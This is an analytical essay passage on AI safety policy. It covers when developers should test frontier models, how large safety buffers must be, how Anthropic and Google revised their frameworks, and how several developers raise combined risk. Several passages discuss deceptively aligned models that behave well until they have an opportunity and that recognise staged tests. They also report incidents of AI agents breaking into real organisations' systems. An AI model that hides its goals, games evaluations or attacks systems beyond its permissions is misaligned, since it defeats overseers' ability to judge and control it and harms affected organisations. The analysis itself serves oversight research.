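The end-of-support effect is very small in this example, because by the time she approaches 10 units, her long survival has convinced her that the tipping point is still just ahead. The effect is much stronger when the tipping point could lie anywhere up to some maximum, since nearly all the possible locations are behind her as she nears it. With the same hazard and discount rates, her activity then approaches the full 2 units per period. If she could see a crossing as soon as it happened and had seen none, she would know that the tipping point was still ahead and would slow to 0.2 units per period.

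A developer's speed affects how soon it reaches such a conclusion. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten doublings and *D* is 0.5. A developer that advances by one doubling a month and reaches 9.5 doublings without a catastrophe should be about 80 percent sure that it has crossed the threshold. A developer that takes a year per doubling should put the probability at only 25 percent at the same point.

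Under the end-of-support effect, the decision-maker relaxes when a catastrophe is most likely to be pending, because she can no longer prevent it. This follows from assuming that she can't reduce the stock, that going further doesn't raise the hazard, and that the loss is the same wherever she is when the catastrophe strikes. But an AI developer may be able to withdraw its system, a more capable system may be more dangerous, and there may be other thresholds further on. If any of these holds, a developer that is nearly sure it has crossed a threshold still has something to gain from restraint. If it can withdraw the system in time, near-certainty is a strong reason to do so.

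### A model that waits for an opportunity

All these calculations assume that a dangerous model reveals itself at a steady rate. A model might instead behave well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as intended during training while keeping a different objective. Until such a model has an opportunity to do serious harm, its hazard rate is close to zero, so a month without incidents is almost no evidence that it is safe.

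The next table starts each time from a 10 percent probability of having crossed.

| Monthly hazard after crossing | After 3 quiet months | After 6 | After 12 | Quiet months needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 24 |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 240 |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | Never |

A developer usually won't know which row applies. Suppose it thinks a dangerous model is equally likely to have a monthly hazard of 0.5 or to be perfectly patient, with a hazard of zero until its opportunity comes. After six quiet months, the probability of having crossed the threshold falls from 10 to 5.5 percent, and more waiting can't bring it below 5.3 percent. By six months, about 95 percent of the remaining risk comes from the patient kind of model, because waiting has mostly ruled out the kind that would have revealed itself anyway.

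Littlewood and Strigini stress that a record without failures supports predictions only for similar conditions of use. Months of good behavior in a chat window are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave once it controls a company's servers. The same problem affects inferences from earlier models to new ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic cites experience with its earlier models as one of four reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten safe models would leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is unsafe. They consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

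A developer would learn more by counting a model's opportunities to do harm than by counting months of waiting. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would take 1 in 10 of its opportunities to do harm. If the model passes up 30 of them, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 0.5 percent. But a developer can't safely offer real opportunities for catastrophe, so it has to stage them. If a dangerous model would recognize nine in ten of these as tests and behave well in those, the same 30 trials would lower the probability only to 7.6 percent.

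A period without reported incidents may also mean only that nobody has noticed the harm yet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. People would notice a large catastrophe sooner, but smaller incidents are the ones that could serve as a warning. If those always took seven months to find, six months without a reported incident after a step would be no evidence that the step was safe.

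Searching for problems can be far more informative than waiting for them to appear. If an audit would expose half of all dangerous models, finding nothing halves the odds of danger. With a monthly hazard of 0.01, halving the odds by waiting would take 69 months without an incident. The value of a clean result depends on how much the audit covers. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident because it left out the transcripts that contained it. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

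## Testing after a fixed multiple of effective compute

In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers tied their tests for dangerous capabilities to growth in effective compute. Each chose an *evaluation interval*, the growth it would allow between rounds of testing. Anthropic and Google also chose a *safety buffer*, the distance below the danger threshold at which a warning test should trigger. Both companies have since dropped the fixed multiples.

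### The original commitments

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for the next level of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, the smaller-scale training that adapts a model after its main training. OpenAI's draft *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its 2024 framework, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase, which it estimated would make a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Increasing effective compute by a fixed multiple carries the same risk each time only under the Pareto belief described earlier, and none of the three companies claimed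 that the risk was constant.

Models come in discrete sizes and thorough tests take time, so a developer that means to stop short of a threshold can easily overshoot it. Anthropic therefore planned tests that would trigger somewhat below the level it was worried about. It set the buffer at sixfold, larger than the fourfold interval between tests, "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place". If all went well, Anthropic would train a model that barely set off the warning and was still below the danger threshold, then keep it on hold until the safeguards were ready.

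Google defined its buffer as the interval between tests. It planned to use warning tests that it was confident a model would pass while still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a critical level.

A buffer requires a test that is easier than the dangerous activity. Anthropic's first autonomy tests were five placeholder tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. They were simpler versions of what a model would need to do to copy itself and survive without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the alarm. Anthropic described the 50 percent mark as a conservative choice that implemented the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting it to a factor of six.

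### How large the buffer must be

The necessary buffer depends on the interval and on how much ability a test can miss. Let *T* be the effective compute at which the danger threshold lies, and let *b* be the buffer, so that the warning test triggers at *T*/*b*. Let *r* be the interval, and suppose that a model's real ability can be worth up to *e* times the effective compute that the test detects. A model can then reach almost *e* × *T*/*b* without setting off the alarm. By the next test it may have grown *r*-fold, to *r* × *e* × *T*/*b*. For this to be no higher than *T*, the buffer must satisfy

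*b* ≥ *r* × *e*

Suppose the threshold is at 600 units and the buffer is sixfold, so the test triggers at 100. A model at 99 units does not trigger it. With a fourfold interval and a perfect test, the next test comes at 396 units, well below the threshold. If the test can underestimate a model by a factor of 1.5, a model that appears to be at 99 may be at about 149, and the next test comes at 594, just below the threshold. The interval and the error multiply (4 × 1.5 = 6), so together they use the whole buffer.

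A sixfold interval with a sixfold buffer leaves no room for error. If the test misses a factor of 1.5, the same model reaches 891 units by the next test, almost 1.5 times the threshold. Google's wording allows for a larger buffer, since the company had to be confident that a model would pass the warning test at least that early, but it did not say how much larger.

The inequality covers the worst case, in which a model falls just short of triggering one test and grows by the full interval before the next. For a sixfold buffer, the table also gives the chance that the first alarm comes too late, assuming the test's trigger point is equally likely to fall anywhere within the interval on a logarithmic scale.

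| Interval | Factor the test can miss | Buffer needed | Chance that the first alarm comes too late with a 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3 | 6x | 0% |
| 4x | 1.5 | 6x | 0% |
| 4x | 2 | 8x | 21% |
| 4x | 3 | 12x | 50% |
| 6x | 1 | 6x | 0% |
| 6x | 1.5 | 9x | 23% |
| 6x | 2 | 12x | 39% |

These figures apply only if the developer stops training while it runs the tests. Anthropic planned to continue, and gave this as its reason for making the buffer larger than the interval. During a training run, a developer adds compute at a fairly steady rate. If a new model takes two months to reach four times the effective compute of the last one tested, it will reach six times a month later. Tests that take a month then use up the difference between the interval and the buffer, which leaves no room for error in the tests. To allow for an error of a factor of 1.5 as well, the buffer would have to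 be nine times.

Gains from fine-tuning and tools also use up the buffer. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic estimated informally that improvements made after a model's main training are worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year, or about 1.3-fold in three months. If a new model has almost four times the compute and almost three months of these improvements, its effective compute may have grown 5.3-fold since the last test. A sixfold buffer would allow the tests to be off by a factor of only 1.14. Under Google's rule, combining both kinds of progress gives a factor of 7.9, which exceeds a sixfold buffer even if the tests are perfect. A rule that requires tests after either kind of progress needs a buffer large enough for both together.

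### Why a sixfold buffer is hard to verify

Test results are scores. To set a warning score that a model would reach at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the danger threshold, a developer has to know how quickly scores rise with effective compute.

Suppose that scores on a dangerous-capability test rise by 10 points each time effective compute doubles. A sixfold buffer is about 2.6 doublings, so the alarm should go off 26 points below the danger level. If scores instead rise by 15 points per doubling near the threshold, 26 points is only 1.7 doublings, and the real buffer is 3.3-fold. That is smaller than the fourfold interval between tests, so the developer could cross the threshold before the next test while believing it was still well below it.

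Anthropic had this problem in the first year of its 2023 policy. In a review of that year, included on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence using its existing techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

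The same review found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability. Such omissions increase *e* in the inequality. A factor of 1.5 is a small allowance for these errors, since it equals only about six weeks of progress at the 2018 to 2024 growth rate.

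### How long the intervals last

That growth rate comes from Anthropic's 2024 policy, which put the average increase in effective compute at about 35-fold a year. This multiplies a 4.2-fold increase in training compute, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and the informal threefold estimate for improvements after the main training. Epoch AI more recently estimated that training compute grows fivefold a year, which would raise the total to 42-fold if the other two estimates still hold. The next table shows how long each interval lasts at these rates.

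| Increase | Counting compute only (5x a year) | Compute and algorithms (14x) | Compute, algorithms and later improvements (42x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5.2 months | 3.2 months | 2.2 months |
| 4x | 10.3 months | 6.3 months | 4.5 months |
| 6x | 13.4 months | 8.1 months | 5.8 months |

A fourfold increase in effective compute can therefore take from about four and a half to ten months, depending on what the developer counts. It could take much less time if AI systems speed up AI research. Anthropic's 2024 policy included a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", at which effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold in a year. At that pace, it would grow fourfold in 2.4 months and more than 30-fold over a six-month interval.

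METR's estimates provide a check on calendar intervals that doesn't rely on effective compute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that AI time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. If the trend continued, that would grow 1.8-fold to 48 hours in three months, and 3.2-fold to 86 hours, more than two working weeks, in six.

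The inequality applies here too. Suppose that the danger threshold is a time horizon of 100 hours and that tests can underestimate a model's time horizon by a factor of 1.5. The warning then has to trigger at or below 37 hours if the developer tests every three months, and at or below 21 hours if it tests every six. A developer that tests half as often therefore has to start treating its models as potentially dangerous much earlier.

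This trend also suggests that a set of tasks can quickly stop being useful. Anthropic's autonomy tasks ranged from two to eight hours, which is two doublings. At METR's rate, models cross that range in about seven months, so a developer that tests every six months would find models within it in only one or two rounds of testing.

Time horizons are an imperfect guide to danger. METR's tasks mostly measure technical work on computers, and the ability to help with biological weapons could grow faster or more slowly. The trend also averages over many public models, whereas one developer may go months without improving on its best model and then train one several times as capable.

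### What effective compute misses

A compute-based interval works only if the measure rises when dangerous abilities do. Effective compute was a reasonable measure when developers improved their models mainly by training them on more text, but much of the recent progress has come from other sources.

One of these is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems. In 2023, Anthropic planned to track effective compute with measures such as cross-entropy loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. But a model can get much better at programming or carrying out a long plan without predicting text any better. In 2024, the company planned to measure on material closer to the dangers, such as coding and science. It still planned to do so during pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, and reinforcement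 learning mostly comes after that.

Anthropic covered these later gains with a calendar interval because, it said, it had no metric that could estimate them more precisely. This works if the gains arrive at a steady rate, but the jump in performance from reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, shows that they may not.

Another source is inference compute, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer, or if its user collects many answers and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that would require 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that makes heavy use of inference. That difference is a factor of 100, or more than three fourfold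 intervals, and it would not trigger any tests scheduled by training compute. All the legal training-compute thresholds that the review examines leave out inference.

Even a test that comes at the right time can miss these gains if it gives the model too little inference compute. For its autonomy tasks, Anthropic set a maximum of about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of a human expert's work. An older and a newer model might do equally well with that budget, even if only the newer one would improve with $10,000. Testers would then miss progress that a well-funded attacker would see. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that fixed-budget tests can miss such improvements and recommends reporting a model's capability across a range of budgets.

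*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a broader measure that adds the logarithm of inference compute to that of training compute, with a weight for each:

*E* = *w*₁ log(training compute) + *w*₂ log(inference compute)

If inference had half the weight of training, a sixteenfold increase in inference compute would count as much as a fourfold increase in training compute. The paper describes the measure as imperfect. This measure would close part of the gap, but the same model would have a different score at each level of inference compute, and a user could raise the score after release without further training by the developer.

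Tools and permissions cause a similar problem. A model that can browse the web, run programs and manage servers can do much more than the same model in a chat window, but its training compute is the same. Partly for this reason, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, suggests reassessing a model when it gains tool access, more inference compute or permission to act as an agent.

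A developer can also produce a capable model with little new training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically requires less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, and that a developer can use distillation to train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Its most general objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. That objection applies to rules based on raw compute, but effective compute is supposed to account for better algorithms.

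The correction for algorithmic progress is unreliable when an algorithm gives a larger gain at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues' lower estimate of the gain from the transformer is 7.9-fold, and their higher one is 29-fold. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute would run one round of tests if it measured the improvement at a scale that gave the lower figure, and two if it measured at a scale that gave the higher.

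### How Anthropic lengthened and then replaced its intervals

In 2023, Anthropic expected that greater danger might call for more frequent tests, perhaps after every twofold increase in effective compute, or for a larger buffer. Its revisions have mostly moved toward less frequent tests or a smaller buffer.

In October 2024, the company kept the fourfold interval but extended the calendar interval from three months to six. It said that testing every three months had forced teams to put frequency ahead of thorough tests and better methods. Its most recent round had finished three days late, and the company believed the delay had improved the results by giving staff more time to draw out the model's abilities. It also aimed to complete the tests and decide what to do within about a month.

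This is a reasonable argument if thorough tests find much more than hurried ones. But a longer interval also needs a larger buffer. At 42-fold growth a year, a developer's effective compute grows about 2.5-fold in three months and 6.5-fold in six. Six months of average progress would therefore have exceeded the original sixfold buffer, even with perfect tests. By the earlier cost formula, doubling the distance between tests makes sense if a worthwhile test costs four times what the developer had assumed, or if overshoot does a quarter of the assumed damage.

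Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, it would informally forecast how a model's results might improve before the next round of testing. It would also have to make a convincing case that the model was far enough from each threshold, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance.

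The 2024 policy had two features that made the fixed interval safer. The company compared each new model with the last one to undergo full testing, so small increases counted cumulatively toward the next full test. Three successive 1.5-fold increases, for example, multiply to about 3.4-fold, and a fourth would bring the total above fourfold and prompt a full test. The policy also allowed the responsible officer to limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold and stronger safeguards were not ready. A developer should take smaller steps like this if it thinks the threshold is close.

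Anthropic kept these intervals in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. By then, the approach depended on tests that could still show that a model was safely below a threshold. In February 2026, the company reported that ruling out a crossing of one of its automated AI research thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. If every new model crosses the threshold, or comes so close that nobody can tell whether it has, a buffer no longer helps a developer decide when to stop.

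Later that month, version 3.0 replaced the testing intervals with regular Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, from July 2026, the company publishes a report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
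- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of automated research or high-stakes misalignment than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

Under the 2026 rules, no increase in effective compute automatically requires an analysis. The rules cover gains from reinforcement learning or tools, which the fourfold rule could miss, if Anthropic judges them significant. But they leave more time for smaller gains to accumulate. Since version 3.4, a report may describe the company's models as of up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that cutoff might therefore not appear in a report for about seven months, unless it qualified for a separate analysis. At METR's rate, time horizons grow nearly fourfold in seven months.

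The consequences have also changed. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model triggered a warning test and the necessary safeguards weren't in place. In a Risk Report, Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its firmest commitments to delay now depend partly on what competitors do. The two sets of rules are hard to compare by frequency alone, because the first schedules tests that can stop training and the second schedules publications.

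### How Google moved to alert thresholds

Google no longer specifies a sixfold interval or buffer. Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google conducts a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance that could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It typically checks for such changes after a round of post-training, using general benchmarks and features such as the model's size and origin.

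Google keeps the buffer as an *alert threshold*, which it sets "marginally earlier" than a critical level. As in 2024, the buffer is meant to warn the company if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If rapid progress makes the buffer too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. Google may also move the threshold closer to the critical level if a model sets off an alert but still seems far from that level.

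Google now aims to give models suitable tools and inference compute during tests, which addresses two weaknesses of the earlier measure. But outsiders can no longer check the inequality, because Google publishes neither the interval nor the buffer. "Marginally earlier" would be enough if full assessments were frequent and accurate, but dangerously little if a model could improve sixfold between them.

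Waiting until an external release to test a model can also be too late for some dangers. A model that automates AI research could do most of its work inside the company before any customer sees it. Google deals with this partly by using evidence of how much its own research is speeding up. It can also run assessments throughout development, but it sets no maximum time between them.

| Rule | What prompts testing or a new analysis | Regular timetable | Stated buffer |
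|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x effective compute | 3 months | 6x |
| Google, 2024 | 6x effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning | At least 6x |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4x effective compute | 6 months of later improvements | None fixed |
| Google, version 3.1 | First external release or a material increase in capability | None | "Marginally earlier" than the critical level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A significantly more capable or riskier model | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | None |

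Readers of the companies' summaries could easily miss these changes. Anthropic's changelog explains the 2024 revisions in detail, but its entry for version 3.0 mentions only a comprehensive rewrite, and it links to a separate post. Google's list of changes gives only dates for versions 2.0 and 3.0, and its entry for 3.1 does not mention the sixfold interval.

This pattern is common, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. The developers' accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of the significant changes, and 30 percent were not mentioned even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and these were harder to find than changes that strengthened one. The exact percentages depend on how finely Zhu divided the commitments. An AI model did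 the first round of classification, and no second person classified the changes independently.

### Fixed intervals and flexible triggers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, including how often they committed to testing. On that criterion, Anthropic, whose fixed intervals were still in force, scored 100 percent because it was the only company to specify both a period of time and an increase in compute. Naver, a South Korean company with a rule of three months or a sixfold improvement, scored 90 percent, and Microsoft, which promised tests at least every six months, scored 75 percent. Seven developers, including Google (10 percent) and OpenAI (0 percent), scored 10 percent or less because they did not commit to a regular schedule.

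Stelling and colleagues note that their scores reflect whether a company made specific commitments, not how good those commitments are, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. A company that promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute could earn full marks even if that measure missed most of a model's new abilities. Google's low score therefore doesn't show that it tests too rarely, but it does mean that outsiders have no date or multiple to check its testing against.

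There is a good case for flexible triggers, which let a developer test when something important changes, such as a new training method, a wider release or a failed safeguard, and avoid repeating expensive tests when little has changed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that fixed schedules may not match when scrutiny is most needed. A predictable schedule can also give a company time to prepare, for example by choosing which documents an outside evaluator will see.

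But someone has to notice the change and decide whether it matters. Words such as "material" and "significantly" leave that decision to a developer that may be in a hurry to release its model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns of a similar bias in occasional outside reviews, because developers may be more willing to commission one when they expect favorable results.

Flexible triggers also depend on a quick check to show whether a full test is needed, and that check can be wrong. Suppose a developer plans to run a full test after every fourfold increase, but its quick check can underestimate the increase by a factor of 1.5. The full test may then come only after a sixfold increase. If the full test can also underestimate by a factor of 1.5, the buffer has to be ninefold instead of sixfold. A fixed maximum time between full tests limits this problem because it doesn't depend on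 anyone noticing an increase.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, lets developers choose when to run some of their tests. Signatories run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute, inference compute, stage of development, who has access to the model or what it can use. They must describe and justify their choice in their safety frameworks. These options cover most of what effective compute misses, but the code sets no minimum frequency for the lighter tests, so a regulator has to judge whether each company's reasons are good enough.

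A developer can combine the two approaches. Anthropic's 2024 policy combined a fourfold interval and a six-month limit with the power to order a full assessment at any time. A stronger version would add triggers for large increases in inference compute, tool access and reinforcement learning, and shorten the time limit when progress sped up. If a developer's tests can underestimate a model's time horizon by a factor of 1.5 and its warning triggers at a third of the dangerous horizon, it would need to run a full test at least every 3.6 months at METR's doubling time. If the horizon began to double every two months, the limit would fall to two months.

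## Several developers stepping at the same time

Testing rules apply to one developer's models at a time, but several companies are scaling at once, and a catastrophe caused by any of them could harm everyone. Each company may take only steps that look safe on their own. The combined risk depends mainly on whether the companies' models share a danger threshold and on how each company responds when another finds a warning sign.

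### From a yes-or-no choice to a choice of level

The *unilateralist's curse* can arise when any one of several people can act in a way that affects everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulfates into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one believes the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for all twenty.

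In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an action and takes it if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one agent acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four agents and 58 percent with five.

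Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The average of the estimates gets more accurate as the group grows, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group.

AI developers choose how far to scale as well as whether to. The frontier is the highest level any of them chooses, and the harm may depend on how far the boldest developer goes beyond the rest. The same arithmetic applies separately at each level. If *G*(*y*) is the chance that one developer stays below level *y*, the chance that at least one of *n* developers reaches it is 1 − *G*(*y*)ⁿ. Suppose five developers each aim for two doublings of effective compute, and their results vary around that target with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Each has a 16 percent chance of exceeding 2.5 doublings, but the chance that at least one does is 58 percent.

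Agents can correct for the curse without talking to one another. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent should ask what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group. In their example, the possible true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

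"The Unilateralist's Curse" acknowledges that many unilateral acts now look admirable, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, and that extra caution does harm where people already defer too much. This objection to caution is weaker for AI companies, because they have commercial reasons to go ahead.

The curse also applies when any one member of a group can spoil a joint effort, such as a pause. If each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of deciding that the pause is a mistake, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will break it.

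### When more developers add risk

Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of testing intervals, that a fourfold step carries a 5 percent risk of crossing the threshold and that every doubling has the same hazard rate. If five developers start at the same level, take identical fourfold steps and face the same threshold, either all of them cross it or none does, so the risk is 5 percent, as it would be for one developer. Fudenberg and Koh assume a common threshold.

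More developers can still make a silent crossing worse. If each dangerous model independently leads to catastrophe at a hazard rate of 0.5 per month, the average time to catastrophe is two months with one such model and about twelve days with five. Developers then have much less time to notice the crossing and retreat.

Developers that aim for the same level may also miss it by different amounts, because each learns only after training how much capability it has gained. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of *n* levels is about 0.85 standard deviations above the average for three developers, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If the standard deviation is half a doubling, five developers that each aim for a fourfold increase will typically raise the frontier about sixfold, and the risk rises from 5 to 6.4 percent.

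The size of the developers' errors can matter more than the number of developers. Going from five developers to ten adds about 0.2 doublings to the average frontier, while doubling the standard deviation of the errors adds almost 0.6. To bring the average frontier back to two doublings, each of the five developers would have to aim for about 1.4 doublings, or a 2.7-fold increase. This correction works only if all of them make it and know roughly how many developers there are.

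The number of developers matters far more if each one's methods give its models their own threshold. When five developers each take a step with an independent 5 percent risk, the chance that at least one crosses its threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. To hold the group's risk at 5 percent, each could accept only about 1 percent, which under the same belief about the threshold means scaling up 1.3-fold instead of fourfold. The group's risk in this case depends on the total number of doublings across all developers, so five steps of 0.4 doublings carry the same risk as one step of two doublings.

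| Developers | Common threshold, identical steps | Common threshold, independent errors | Separate thresholds | Risk each can accept if thresholds are separate and the group's limit is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 6.4% | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.9% | 40.1% | 0.5% |

Which column applies depends on the danger. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends mostly on what it knows and can do, so different developers' models probably become dangerous at similar levels, apart from differences in safeguards. Whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend may depend much more on how that developer trained it. If a common threshold and separate thresholds are equally likely, and everyone takes identical steps, five developers have a combined risk of 13.8 percent.

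### Successive overtaking

Developers often take turns moving ahead instead of stepping together. Suppose developers A and B both have models at 1 unit of effective compute, and each aims for four times the compute of the other's latest model. B trains a model at 4 units, and A then trains one at 16. The frontier has moved 16-fold in one round, although neither developer exceeded its rival by more than fourfold.

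A rule that requires tests after every fourfold increase still works for each developer individually. A's models grow 16-fold, so A has to test at 4 units and again at 16. When B then goes from 4 units to 64, it has to test at 16 and 64. But the rule doesn't require B to respond when A's tests set off a warning, so it doesn't limit how far the frontier moves while A prepares its safeguards.

Taking turns does not in itself speed up the frontier. Each developer's effective compute grows 16-fold per round, and a round takes about nine months at the earlier estimate of 42-fold growth a year. With several developers, though, the frontier can keep moving after one of them stops.

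Public models overtake one another often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

When a developer overtakes the leader, much of its step can be catching up. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 7.3 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro but only about 3 points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later by 1.3 points, a difference too small for the index to measure reliably. The fourfold lead in the example may therefore be larger than a typical one. Still, Google's step was more than twice as large as the amount it moved the frontier, and if thresholds are separate, all of that step adds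 risk.

### The effective margin

Suppose the danger threshold lies at 600 units and A's warning test triggers at 100, which gives A the sixfold buffer discussed earlier. A's latest model sets off the warning, and A stops to prepare safeguards. A is 2.6 doublings below the threshold and may think it has that much room.

B's tests miss the danger, or B decides to continue anyway. B then trains a model with 400 units of effective compute, four times as much as A's. A third developer, C, trains one with four times as much as B's, or 1,600 units. C has now crossed the threshold, while A is still at 100 units and following its own policy.

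The *effective margin* is the distance from the frontier to the danger threshold, less what all developers together can add before they act on a warning. In doublings,

effective margin = log₂(*T*/*M*) − *g*

Here *T* is the danger threshold, *M* is the frontier when the warning comes, and *g* is the growth developers add before they act. In the example, *T*/*M* is 6.

| What happens after A's warning | Growth added, in doublings | Effective margin, in doublings |
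|---|---|---|
| Every developer stops | 0 | 2.6 |
| B goes 4x further, then everyone stops | 2 | 0.6 |
| B goes 4x further, then C goes 4x beyond B | 4 | −1.4 |

With a negative margin, a developer can cross the threshold before the warning has any effect. The margin can also be calculated in time. At 42-fold growth a year, the frontier gains about 0.45 doublings a month and uses up a sixfold buffer in less than six months. If A needs six months to prepare its safeguards and the others keep to that pace, the effective margin is already negative when the warning comes.

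Developers could in principle allow for one another by making their buffers larger. Allowing for one further fourfold step by a rival would raise a sixfold buffer to 24-fold, and allowing for two would raise it to 96-fold. Warnings would then have to trigger on models far below the danger threshold. The right size would also be hard to choose. When Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, it said that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. Shortening the time between one developer's warning and everyone's response would be more practical.

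### Shared methods, warnings and experience

Developers that train their models in similar ways are likely to make similar errors. If the errors in their steps have a correlation of *ρ*, the average amount by which the highest level exceeds the target is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, five developers would push the frontier an average of 0.41 doublings beyond their target instead of 0.58. But the shared part of the error moves all five in the same direction, so they could overshoot together, and none would discover it by comparing its results with the others'.

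Developers' methods for making models behave as intended may have common weaknesses too. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes two main kinds of alignment training in use. A developer can reward a model for following a written set of principles, but the model may behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. A developer can also build on good patterns the model has learned from its original training data, but the model may stop following them when trained intensively on difficult goals. Pachocki connects the first weakness to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and thinks another company's recent incidents probably showed the second.

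If all developers depend on these methods, their thresholds are probably closer together. In the earlier example with five developers, this lowers the chance that at least one crosses its threshold from 22.6 percent toward 5 percent, but raises the chance that all five cross at once from about 1 in 3 million toward the same 5 percent. Pachocki expects the world to need powerful, aligned AI to defend against rogue systems, and if all the developers cross at once, there may be none left with such an AI.

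Having more developers can improve safety if they share their warnings. Suppose five developers' models all have the same dangerous property, and each developer's tests have an independent 50 percent chance of detecting it. If they pool their results, the chance that at least one detects it is 97 percent. But they would also pool their false alarms, and the benefit disappears if every developer tests for the wrong property.

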